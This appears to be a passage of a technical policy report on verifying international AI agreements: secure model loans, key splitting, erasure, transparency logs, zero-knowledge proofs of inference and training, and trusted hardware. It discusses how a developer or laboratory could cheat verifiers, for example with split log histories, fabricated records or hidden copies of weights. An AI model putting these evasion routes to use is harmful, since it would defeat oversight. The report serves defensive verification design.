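RAND believes that construction of the new sites could start today with proven technologies. In 2024 it thought SL5 was not yet achievable, but a site that only runs fixed software to answer questions is much easier to defend than one where hundreds of researchers change the code every day. The new sites are still a proposal, and RAND's next steps are detailed design and prototypes.

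Such a building would suit a borrowed model in some ways, because a visiting laboratory needs to ask questions and collect answers. But fixed software would limit much of the testing and retraining that are the main reason to hold a copy. The sender would give up control of the file, and the recipient would get little more than it could get by visiting. Data diodes can stop outside hackers, but they can't stop a government that owns the site from rebuilding it after the sender's inspectors leave.

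### One transfer, step by step

Suppose a developer in one country lends a finished model to a laboratory in another for 30 days of testing. RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) has a checklist of controls for model weights that calls for encryption in storage and in transit, hashes and signatures to detect changes, and access for authorised staff only. The checklist names no particular algorithm or device standard, but suitable ones exist for most steps of such a loan.

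| Step | Applicable standard | What the standard cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and sign | SHA-256, OpenSSF Model Signing, FIPS 204 | Whether customers use the same model |
| Encrypt | AES, in a device validated to FIPS 140-3 | What the recipient does after decryption |
| Manage and deliver the key | SP 800-57, FIPS 203 | Whether a key holder is honest |
| Split the key | ISO/IEC 19592-2 | Who should hold the shares |
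| Ship | SP 800-53, media protection | Customs and diplomatic custody |
| Log each access | SP 800-53, audit | Use on machines outside the log |
| Delete | SP 800-88 | Copies that nobody declared |

The developer first removes the training program's working values from the checkpoint, since most tests don't need them. For a model with one trillion weights, this cuts the checkpoint from 14 TB to 2 TB. The developer then hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a specification for signing models this way. One of its options records each signature in a public log. That would suit an open model but could reveal a confidential transfer, so the developer would sign with its own private key instead. FIPS 204 specifies a type of signature that should withstand future quantum computers.

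Next, the developer encrypts the files with a new key used only for this shipment, so that a leak of the key would not expose any others. The usual choice is AES with a 256-bit key. In GCM, its most common mode, one encrypted message can hold at most about 69 gigabytes. The developer must therefore split a 2 TB model into at least 30 pieces, and each piece should carry a number that the encryption also protects, so that nobody can drop or reorder pieces. A device validated to FIPS 140-3 should create and hold the key. NIST's guide to key management, SP 800-57, covers keys from creation to destruction.

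The other government may not trust FIPS certificates. The standard closely follows an international one, but the American and Canadian governments run the certification programme. In 2014 NIST dropped a random-number generator from its recommendations after researchers came to suspect that the NSA had built a back door into it. AES is public, so each country could use devices from its own suppliers and still read the same files, but neither could then be sure how the other's device handles the key.

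The key must travel separately from the drive. If it goes over a network, the two sides should use the post-quantum key exchange in FIPS 203. AES with a 256-bit key should resist attack by a quantum computer, but a spy could record an ordinary key exchange today and break it with one years later. By then the model may be obsolete, though it could still reveal training methods. The SL5 Standard does not specify post-quantum key exchange.

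### Three keyholders out of five

Anyone who holds the whole key can open the file, so the developer should not give the whole key to one person. The SL5 Standard requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, and one of them must be a custodian with the highest clearance. For a transfer between states, the key can also be split into five shares, any three of which are enough to rebuild it.

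The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. The sender treats the key as a number *s*, picks two random numbers *a* and *b*, and draws the curve

*y* = *s* + *ax* + *bx*²

Each keyholder receives one point on the curve, at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Three points are enough to work out the curve and therefore *s*. Every possible key has a curve that fits any two points, so two keyholders who pool their shares learn nothing about the key.

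In a toy example, the key is 42, *a* = 15 and *b* = 8. Dividing each result by 97 and keeping only the remainder gives the five shares 65, 7, 62, 36 and 26. The first three keyholders can recover the key by calculating 3 × 65 − 3 × 7 + 62 = 236 and dividing by 97, which leaves a remainder of 42. A real key works the same way, except that a number of about 78 digits replaces 97.

The mathematics does not determine who should get the shares. Suppose any three of five shares can open the model, and the sending side holds two, the receiving side two and a neutral body one. The recipient could then open the model with only the neutral body's help. If the sending side holds three shares instead, nobody can open the model without it. The sender could also open it alone, but this hardly matters because it already has the model. The disadvantage for the recipient is that the sender can stall the inspection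 by withholding its shares.

Somebody also has to combine three shares, and the machine that does this briefly holds the whole key. If the laboratory controls that machine, it can keep the key. The parties could combine the shares inside a sealed device that both have examined, but they would then need to trust the device's electronics, a problem that warhead inspectors also faced.

### Arrival and use

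When the drive arrives, staff from both countries check the seals and hash the encrypted file before anyone releases a share of the key. If the hash is wrong, the file has been damaged or swapped, and the key remains safe. If both checks pass, they assemble the key, decrypt the files and compare their hashes with the signed manifest. They should also compare the hashes with any commitment the developer made earlier, since the developer could have signed a manifest for a weaker model.

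From that day on, the laboratory logs every use of the weights. Each entry can include the hash of the previous entry, so removing or altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. The laboratory sends the latest hash to the developer every evening, so it cannot later rewrite that day's log undetected. This protects existing entries, but the log will not include tests on a machine that the laboratory never connected to it.

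The *Confidential Inference Paper*, which Anthropic hosts, points out that a model's calculations need direct access to the values of its weights, so encryption can't help much at this stage. A technician with full control of an ordinary machine can save the decrypted weights to another drive. The five keyholders controlled the first opening of the file, but the saved copy can be used without a key.

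The steps above protect the model well from theft in transit but hardly at all from the recipient. The two governments could try to protect against the recipient by using chips that hide the weights from their own operator, or by posting guards from both countries around the machine.

### Deleting the copy

After 30 days, the laboratory has to delete the model. SP 800-88, NIST's guide to disposing of storage media, describes three degrees of erasure. "Clearing" defeats simple recovery tools, "purging" defeats laboratory techniques, and "destroying" also leaves the drive unusable.

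The quickest way to purge an encrypted drive is to destroy the key. If the sending side holds three of the five key shares, it can destroy them without having to trust the recipient, and the remaining two cannot reconstruct the key. This works only for copies that are still encrypted, and only if nobody kept the key after assembling it.

Any decrypted copies need a different method. Overwriting is unreliable on solid-state drives, because they keep spare storage that the computer cannot normally reach and move data around without reporting it. For secret data, the NSA's rules call for grinding these drives into particles about 2 millimetres across. The two countries could agree in advance to do this in front of witnesses, since a few drives cost very little compared with a frontier model. The laboratory will be less willing to grind up its AI chips, whose memory may also hold remnants of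 sensitive data, as Guo and Tomlinson warn.

RAND's checklist advises model owners to back up their weights regularly. This is sensible for the developer, but a laboratory that does the same creates another copy that it has to find and destroy 30 days later.

Researchers have a method, called proof of secure erasure, for checking that a machine's memory has been wiped without destroying the machine. The operator fills the entire memory with values that a checker can predict. The checker then asks for the values at random locations and allows very little time for each answer. If the machine has kept an old file, it lacks room to store some of the values and cannot recalculate them before the time runs out. For a borrowed model, the laboratory would be the operator and the developer's home state would be the checker.

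samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes how the engineering company Amodo Design tested this on small hardware. The values come from a long chain of hash calculations, each of which depends on earlier ones. Amodo's processor could calculate 40.9 million hashes per second. If the checker allows one millisecond, a cheat has time for about 40,900 hashes. Amodo therefore arranged the chain so that recalculating any missing value would take at least 65,536 hashes.

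This safety margin makes the wipe slow because the machine has to calculate and discard many intermediate values. The first version would have calculated about 2,000 values for each one it kept, and would have taken 61 hours to fill 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes). Amodo then divided the memory into smaller blocks with shorter chains. It now estimates that wiping one compute tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting the drives.

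The drives take much longer. Amodo filled a 1 TB drive that could supposedly write 4,000 megabytes per second. It reached that speed only for roughly the first 12 gigabytes, then slowed sharply, and filling the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 tray would take about a day. Writing to several drives at once might be faster, but Amodo has not tested this yet.

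The one-day wipe time is an estimate for one tray, which is only part of a rack. The figure of more than 100 TB left unwiped is an outside reader's calculation from Amodo's table of memory that a wipe cannot reach, mostly spare storage inside the drives. Readers have sometimes taken both figures as results of a test on a full rack, but Amodo did not do such a test. If the calculation is right, the unwiped storage could hold 50 copies of a 2 TB model. Amodo hopes to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped, though this seems to refer to the memory that the operating system needs during the wipe rather than to the drives' hidden storage.

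The wipe also has to cover every connected device at the same time. Otherwise the laboratory could move the file to a second drive while the checker examines the first, then move it back. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it. Designers could avoid much of the trouble by keeping drives out of the machines that run the model, so only the faster memory needs wiping.

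After the drives are erased, both sides can sign a certificate of the kind SP 800-88 recommends, listing each drive's serial number, the erasure method and the name of the person who checked the erasure. The certificate can't account for copies on drives that neither side knows about.

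## Cryptographic proofs about weights and audit records

The prover can keep its models and records at home and send only short values computed from them, so a foreign laboratory never has a copy of the weights to delete. A verifier can use these values to detect later changes to a file or log, and newer methods can prove that a particular model gave a particular answer. But these methods can't show that a record was true when the prover wrote it.

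### Committing to a model

To commit to a file *m*, the prover chooses a random number *r*, usually 32 bytes long, and sends the verifier

*C* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*)

Here *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two byte strings end to end. To open the commitment, the prover gives *r* and *m* to an inspector, who recomputes the hash and compares it with *C*.

The commitment has to be hiding, meaning that nobody can work out anything about *m* from *C*, and binding, meaning that the prover cannot find a different file that fits *C*. The random number makes it hiding, because even someone who guesses the file correctly cannot test the guess. The hash function makes it binding, because a brute-force search for two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

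Hashing weights together with a random number is also useful, even though nobody could guess a trillion weights. If a developer published a plain hash of its weights, a thief could use it to convince a buyer that a stolen copy was genuine.

The prover should commit to each checkpoint as it saves it, as well as to the finished model, because a commitment to the finished model alone reveals nothing about how the developer trained it. Suppose an inspector asks six months later for the 400th of 1,000 checkpoints, and the prover knows that it would reveal forbidden training. The prover can't substitute an innocent checkpoint, because the hash would not match. If it had committed to a false checkpoint during the run, re-running the recorded training steps would probably show that they don't lead to or from that checkpoint. The verifier has to receive each commitment during the run and record the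 time, because a prover that sends all 1,000 at the end has had months to fabricate them.

The prover can also commit to a training run before it starts. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose that the developer first publish a single hash covering the training data, the starting weights and a private description of the model's design. The developer would organize the data and weights as Merkle trees, so it could later open one batch of data or one layer of the model without revealing the rest.

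A prover can always refuse to open a commitment, or claim to have lost the random number needed to open it. An agreement would have to treat either response as a failed check.

### An audit trail that only grows

The borrowed model's log in the previous section was a chain of hashes. To check an old entry, a verifier has to follow the chain to the latest hash, which can take up to a million steps in a log with a million records. A Merkle tree cuts this to 20 steps.

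The best-known logs of this kind record website certificates, which browsers use to confirm that they have reached the real site. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, set out the rules. The log keeper hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, is left:

hash of a record = *H*(0 ‖ record)

hash of a pair = *H*(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

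The 0 or 1 at the front stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record.

To prove that the fourth record is in a log of seven, the log keeper sends three hashes: the hash of the third record, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last three. The verifier hashes the fourth record and combines the result with each of the three hashes in that order. If the final value matches the root, the record is in the log.

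Each step up the tree halves the number of hashes, so a log with 2²⁰ records (1,048,576) has 20 steps. The proof contains one 32-byte hash per step, so it is 640 bytes long. For a log with a billion records, it would be 960 bytes.

These proofs can leak a little information because they include the hash of a neighbouring record. If that record is short, someone may be able to guess it and check the guess against the hash. The prover can prevent this by adding a separate random number to every record before hashing it, as in a commitment.

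The log keeper can also prove that nobody has rewritten earlier records. Suppose the log had four records yesterday and has seven today, and the verifier kept yesterday's root. The log keeper sends one hash, which covers the three new records. The verifier joins it to the old root and hashes the pair. If the result matches today's root, the first four records are unchanged and in the same order. Other sizes can require more hashes. Going from three records to seven, for example, takes four. But for a million records, a proof never needs more than 21 hashes, and the verifier does not have to see any of the records.

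### Different histories for different governments

A dishonest log keeper could maintain two trees, showing its own country's regulator a log that includes a dangerous training run and foreign inspectors a log that omits it. Each tree would pass every test above, because the tests only compare a tree with itself.

If a log keeper shows governments different versions of the log, they can expose this by comparing signed tree heads. A signed tree head contains the log's root, the number of records and the time, signed together by the log keeper. Two signed tree heads with the same number of records but different roots prove fraud, and both carry the log keeper's signature. If the numbers of records differ, the governments can ask for a proof that the longer log extends the shorter one, which the log keeper cannot produce if the versions conflict.

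Web browsers have found it hard to organise the exchange of tree heads, which Laurie and colleagues call "gossip" and leave to future research. They warn that users must meanwhile treat each log as a trusted third party. *CTng* (Kong, 2026) still lists parallel views among the weaknesses of certificate logs. *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (transparency.dev, 2025) describes one remedy, in which independent witnesses check that a log has only grown and countersign its tree heads. Users then accept only tree heads with enough countersignatures.

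Checking that everyone has been shown the same history should be much easier for governments than for web browsers. A dozen treaty members could do it by sending each other a few hundred bytes a day, while millions of browsers would have to compare the histories they received without revealing which websites their users visit. In an agreement between only two states, there is just one foreign verifier, so the prover gains little from creating a second history unless it also wants to mislead its own regulator.

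The software that checks the proofs still has to work correctly. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a 2026 flaw in a program that was supposed to require evidence from several independent logs. The program counted entries instead of logs, so one compromised log could meet the requirement alone by supplying several entries.

### Notaries for sensitive records

In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published a more general design. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) compares the design to a notary's office. Someone signs a statement about a product, such as a test report, and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and its own entry rules, adds the statement to a log that can only grow, and returns a signed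 receipt. Anyone can check the receipt later without contacting the service.

The design is meant for software suppliers, but much of it would suit an AI agreement. If a statement is too large or too sensitive to submit, its owner can register just a hash of it. The same statement can also go to several services, so each state could run its own service and require a receipt from it, without having to trust the other's log.

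Birkholz and colleagues warn that even with a log of hashes, someone who compares it with related databases might learn when a company built, signed and uploaded its products. A rival watching a developer's log could notice a burst of checkpoints and infer that a large training run was under way. The prover could disguise such bursts by registering a fixed number of entries every day, some of them empty.

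A bank can spot a fraudulent certificate in a public certificate log because it knows which certificates it has requested. A verifier could not check an AI developer's log this way, since nobody outside the developer knows which training runs took place, and would need another way to find false records.

### How many records to check

The verifier can choose records at random and check each one thoroughly, for example by re-running the computation. If a share *p* of the records is false, a single check misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss with probability

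(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find what *n* clean checks rule out, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* checks find no false records, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 3/*n* of the records are false. If the share were higher, the prover would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all.

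| Clean checks | Share of false records ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% or more |
| 3,000 | 0.1% or more |
| 30,000 | 0.01% or more |

Checking 300 records is as informative about a log of a billion records as about a log of a million. But sampling is very poor at finding a single false record. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one among a million, the verifier would have to check 950,000 records.

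The rule holds only if the prover has committed to all the records beforehand and can't predict which ones the verifier will check. The two sides can choose the records together. The prover commits to a secret random number, the verifier announces another, and the prover then opens its commitment to reveal the first number. They use the sum to pick the records, so neither side can steer the selection.

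Each check must also be able to detect a false record. If a check detects only half of the false records it examines, 300 clean checks rule out only a false-record rate of 2 per cent or more. Rounding differences between runs make false records harder to detect. Baker and colleagues think that developers can remove these differences when running a trained model, for instance by recording the random seeds, re-running whole batches of requests and calculating with whole numbers.

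Some records also matter more than others, since one false entry could hide a month of training on 10,000 chips, while thousands of others might cover a few seconds each. The verifier should therefore sample in proportion to chip-hours, so a job that used twice as many chip-hours is twice as likely to be checked. The 3/*n* limit then applies to the share of chip-hours with false records.

### Proving what a model answered

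Re-running a job requires access to the weights, but a zero-knowledge proof would let the verifier check an answer from abroad without that access. The prover first commits to its weights *W*, then proves that it knows weights matching the commitment and that running the model with them on a question *x* gives the answer *y*. A good proof system accepts every true claim, rejects almost every false one, and reveals nothing about *W* beyond the claim.

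Most of these systems turn the model's calculation into a large set of equations, and then into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if the verifier tests one point chosen at random from *N* points, a false claim passes the check with a probability of at most *d*/*N*. With a degree of about a million and 2¹²⁴ possible points, that is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁴. As with sampling, the prover has to commit to its figures before it learns which point the verifier will test. The random point usually comes from a hash of the commitments, so the verifier doesn't need to be online.

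These proofs require exact arithmetic, which AI chips normally don't provide, so the developer has to convert the model to whole numbers. This changes the model slightly. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) converted Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model with about 32 billion weights. The converted model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's 86 per cent of the time. Converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A proof covers only the converted model, so the developer would have to use that version for customers as well as inspectors.

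Proofs have improved quickly. In 2024, zkLLM could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B on one graphics chip, which is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Each proof costs about 6.4 cents, so proving the answers to 10,000 test questions would cost about $640.

But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg warns that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 of them. A verifier who requested 100 proofs a day could collect that many in 200 days without breaking any rule. Sable is therefore meant for open models, and a government that wants to keep its model's weights secret would need a system that hides them.

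Anthropic released such a system, FlashProve, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that it could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. According to Solberg, FlashProve can prove answers from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400.7 billion weights, about 16 billion of them active for each token. FlashProve handles 111 tokens per second on one H100 chip, so a passage of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds, though it works in batches of 24. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), proving takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as running the model.

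By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after the given passage. Solberg points out that FlashProve does not check random sampling, which chatbots commonly use to vary their answers, and would accept a reply that the developer had cut short. A computer has checked the mathematical proof of the protocol's security, but Anthropic has only tested the programs that run the protocol.

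Each commitment in FlashProve can also serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million passages. This is enough for an inspection but not for a popular chatbot. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a way to remove this limit by disguising the weights in a new way for each proof. The method needs about 32 bytes of storage per weight, or 32 TB for a model with one trillion weights.

Some researchers save time by proving only a random part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the intermediate results in a Merkle tree and then opens a few. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. However, each proof includes the weights used in the opened part, so a foreign verifier could gradually collect them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proved sampled layers of a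 larger model, Llama-2-70B, but reports only one run at that size.

A full proof would let a foreign tester confirm which model answered its questions. Britain's AISI cannot confirm this through an ordinary interface. The tester would still not know whether customers get the same model unless it also demanded proofs for a sample of their conversations. The prover sees the test questions. It may also have to reveal the model's design, because the verifier normally needs to know which calculation the proof covers.

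### Proving how a model was trained

Early attempts to prove that a developer had trained a model relied on re-running parts of the training. In 2021 Hengrui Jia, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning", in which the developer keeps regular checkpoints, the order of the training data and the settings, and the verifier repeats the stretches in which the weights changed most. Within two years, other researchers had found ways to forge these records with little computation. A forger could make most changes small enough to fall within the tolerance for rounding errors, and include a few genuine training steps with large changes for the verifier to select.

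Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud suggested further checks in 2023. In their scheme, the developer gives the verifier a "training transcript" with the data, settings and checkpoints. A model tends to do slightly better on examples it has just seen than on ones it has yet to see, so the verifier can test whether each checkpoint fits the claimed order of the data. This test caught the forgeries known at the time, but it relies on an observation about how models behave, so a cleverer forgery might get past it. The verifier also has to see the data and the weights.

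Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid that disclosure. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that a developer used only permitted data and didn't skip or reorder any steps. The verifier sees hashes of the starting and final models, the data and the rules, but none of the training examples. Proofs like this are still slow. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion weights, even though the step adjusts only a small add-on to the model. At that rate, proving a million steps would take almost eight years on one machine.

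Proving one property of a finished model takes less computation than proving how it was trained. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of every training step from audits of a single property, such as whether a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on examples the auditor chooses. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) carries out this kind of audit on models of up to 13 billion weights. A 512-token test of the largest model takes about 131 seconds, and the commitment takes roughly two more minutes per billion weights. Because the proof doesn't cover the training run, the computation required doesn't grow with the run's length, but the proof also can't show whether a developer trained for longer than an agreement allows.

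| System | Largest model | What it proves | Proving time | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One pass through the model | Under 15 minutes | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | A whole reply | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, 16 billion active | One token by default | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token passage | Yes |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | One step of fine-tuning an add-on | About 250 seconds | Yes |
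| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | A checkpoint's score | 131 seconds, plus the commitment | Yes |

Nobody has produced a cryptographic proof of a frontier model's entire training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that doing so would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself, but think they can avoid most of that computing by proving only random samples of the training.

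In this design, the developer hashes six sets of intermediate results per layer at every training step. The auditor signs the list of hashes, then picks a step at random. The developer repeats that step on its own chips and proves in zero knowledge that the results match the hashes. The proof would cover the chips' actual rounded arithmetic, so nobody would need to convert the model.

They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run, mostly because the chips would have to add numbers in a fixed order. The estimate leaves out the cost of producing the proofs. For a model with 405 billion weights, each saved copy would take up 810 GB, so the developer would keep only the last 100 steps (81 TB) and recreate older ones from checkpoints.

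This is still a plan, with 13 open problems and no working prototype, and the paper estimates that it will take about three years. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models like Llama 4 Maverick that use only some of their weights at a time. These are serious gaps, since many frontier models depend on such methods. But forecasts in this field can quickly become outdated. The paper said in June 2026 that existing systems levelled off at about 13 billion weights, and FlashProve went far beyond that five months later.

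### False and missing records

A developer could write "safety test passed" without running the test, commit to the record, and successfully open the commitment a year later. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that registering a statement proves only who made it. They also acknowledge that people can register some statements and withhold others. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that cryptography can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

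Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer could fabricate a detailed record, with consistent commitments for computing that never happened, so they want network taps to tie the records to real traffic between the chips.

Missing records are harder to find, because the verifier can't sample something that isn't in the log. Refusing to recognise any model without a receipt would help with models that a developer releases, but not with models it uses in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes accounting for chip-hours instead, as in the data-centre example at the start of the report. The data centre would have to show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

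In that example, the data centre had 21.6 million chip-hours available and declared 15 million. If the verifier samples by chip-hours and finds 3,000 clean records, it can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.1 per cent of the declared hours, or 15,000, are false. But it still knows nothing about the 6.6 million undeclared hours. Better proofs would lower the 15,000-hour limit, but power meters, inspectors and whistleblowers would do far more to account for the undeclared hours.

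### Who keeps the originals

A hash can't be used to re-run a job unless someone has kept the original data. This data can include medical records, private conversations or a government's classified files, so even storing it is risky. Some customers also pay for services that promise to keep nothing.

Baker and colleagues suggest five ways to reduce the risk, which an agreement could combine:

- People and companies with little data could simply state that their use follows the rules. A large violation would then need an impractical number of accomplices, though small customers might not notice if a smaller model than the declared one handled their requests.
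- Large customers could store their own data and produce it when asked.
- The developer could delete data after a short time, perhaps days, if the checks find nothing wrong.
- It could encrypt the data and keep it in a secure building, in the owner's country.
- It could keep only a small random sample.

Keeping a sample may be the easiest option, but the prover might try to influence which records are in it. If the rule is to keep every record whose hash starts with three zeros, a cheating prover could make harmless changes to a forbidden record until its hash starts with something else. Baker and colleagues therefore prefer to let the verifier choose from a list of hashes without seeing the data. Even then, a prover that learns the choice while its chips are still working might run duplicates of a job until the verifier picks a harmless one.

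Customer data is cheap to store. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing it for a month would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a large model. Training history takes far more space because of the checkpoints.

In most of these arrangements, the originals stay in the prover's country and the verifier holds only hashes. The prover can therefore destroy evidence, although it cannot alter the evidence unnoticed. The storage period also limits later investigations. If the developer deletes its data after a week and a whistleblower comes forward after a month, the verifier can prove that the records once existed but can no longer find out what was in them.

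## Experiments on secure hardware that hides weights while they run

Zero-knowledge proofs can confirm a model's answer without revealing its weights, but producing a proof takes dozens of times as much computing as producing the answer. A trusted execution environment does a similar job with only a few per cent more computing. It also hides the weights from the people who run the machine, so a developer could in principle let a foreign laboratory run a model without seeing its weights. But everyone involved has to trust the chip, and in 2025 university researchers broke the leading trusted execution environments with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

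### How a chip vouches for its software

A trusted execution environment is a closed-off part of a processor and its memory. The processor encrypts whatever a protected program keeps in memory, so the computer's operating system and administrator cannot read it. Schneier points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this separates the roles of the cloud company that runs the chip, the manufacturer that secures it, and the customer that controls the data.

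Server processors from Intel (SGX and the newer TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP) offer such environments. Nvidia's H100 and later AI chips have a matching mode called confidential computing. A protected program on the main processor checks the AI chip, then extends the protection to it.

Before sending any weights, their owner needs evidence that the machine is genuine and is running the agreed program. Attestation supplies it. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe much the same steps:

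1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the protected software loads, the chip hashes each layer of it, from the firmware up to the test program. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The program creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
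4. The weight owner sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing this number, the measurements and the program's new public key.
5. The owner checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurements match software it has examined.
6. If all three checks pass, the owner uses the public key to send the key to its encrypted weights. Only the protected program can recover that key and decrypt the weights.

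The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The owner can find the expected measurements by building the program from its source code and hashing the result. The people who wrote the test questions can run the same checks before sending them, so neither side has to trust the other's claims.

A valid attestation report identifies the program that started, but that program may still have flaws that leak data. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) warns that the hardware does not itself stop a protected program from sending data over a network or writing it to a disk. Both sides therefore have to read the code closely. The hardware also cannot stop the operator from switching the machine off.

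### Tests that neither side can read

With attestation, a foreign evaluator could test a model it never sees, and the model's owner could run a test it never reads.

The owner might worry that the evaluator's hidden questions would extract the weights from the model. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides approve a program that outputs only "pass" or "fail" and lets the tests run the model without reading individual weights. The evaluator could also reveal more of its questions, but this would make it easier for the developer to cheat. AISI has run a pilot of confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. All three wanted the pilot to work, so it did not show how confidential testing would fare with a hostile partner.

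Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, built a prototype for audits between parties that do not trust each other. The developer loads its encrypted model and the auditor loads its encrypted test. The protected program runs the test, outputs one overall score and publishes a signed statement. In simplified form, this is

Sign(*m*, *H*(*W*), *H*(*Q*), *R*)

where *m* is the program's measurement, *W* the weights, *Q* the test code and questions, and *R* the score. A verifier can compare *H*(*W*) with the developer's earlier commitment. When a customer later uses the model in a similar environment, the program there hashes the weights and refuses to run if they differ from the ones that passed.

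The prototype also deals with a weakness of plain hashes, which change completely even if a developer only rounds its weights. Schnabl and colleagues round the weights inside the protected environment, which then signs a statement that the rounded file came from the original.

The system was tested on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no AI chip, with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The model received 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

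| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | AI chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave itself made the model only about 10 per cent slower, but it roughly doubled the cost because the researchers had to rent a larger machine. Nearly all the rest of the gap came from running the model without an AI chip. The lower accuracy is more worrying for a verifier. To fit the model into the enclave, the researchers rounded each weight to 4 bits and gave the model less room for text. A test of dangerous abilities under those conditions could make a model look safer than it is.

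### The slowdown on AI chips

AI chips remove most of these problems. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) compared the speed of an H100 with its confidential mode on and off. Turning the mode on slowed Llama 3.1 8B from 132.4 to 123.3 tokens per second, or by 6.85 per cent. The slowdown was close to zero for the version with 70 billion weights, which were rounded to fit on one chip. This is probably because a larger model spends more of its time calculating inside the chip and less passing encrypted data in and out.

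At those speeds, one H100 could generate 500-token answers to 10,000 questions in a little over 11 hours, about 45 minutes longer than without the protection. The same work would take the Cambridge enclave a month.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured performance when many users send requests at once. The loss of throughput stayed fairly steady, but the larger of the two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than it handled without the protection. A developer that wanted to run its whole public service this way would have to buy spare capacity, but an inspector with a fixed list of questions would hardly notice the difference.

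Frontier models are too big for one chip, and in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of multi-GPU support among secure hardware's limits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that changes to software and settings made confidential mode run almost as fast as ordinary mode. Slow performance is therefore no longer a good reason to reject secure hardware for inspections.

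However, few outsiders can use Nvidia's confidential mode on a frontier model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of four major vendors offered it through the interfaces customers use to reach their models. Google, for example, sells protected virtual machines but does not offer the protection through its interface for Gemini. A foreign tester would have to negotiate a special arrangement.

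### Signed records of which model acted

In 2026 several groups attached evidence to everything a model does, not only to single test scores. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) ran AI agents on an Intel TDX processor with an H100 GPU. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test AI under supervision before release. KNOX is meant to give regulators in several countries evidence that each can check separately without seeing the weights.

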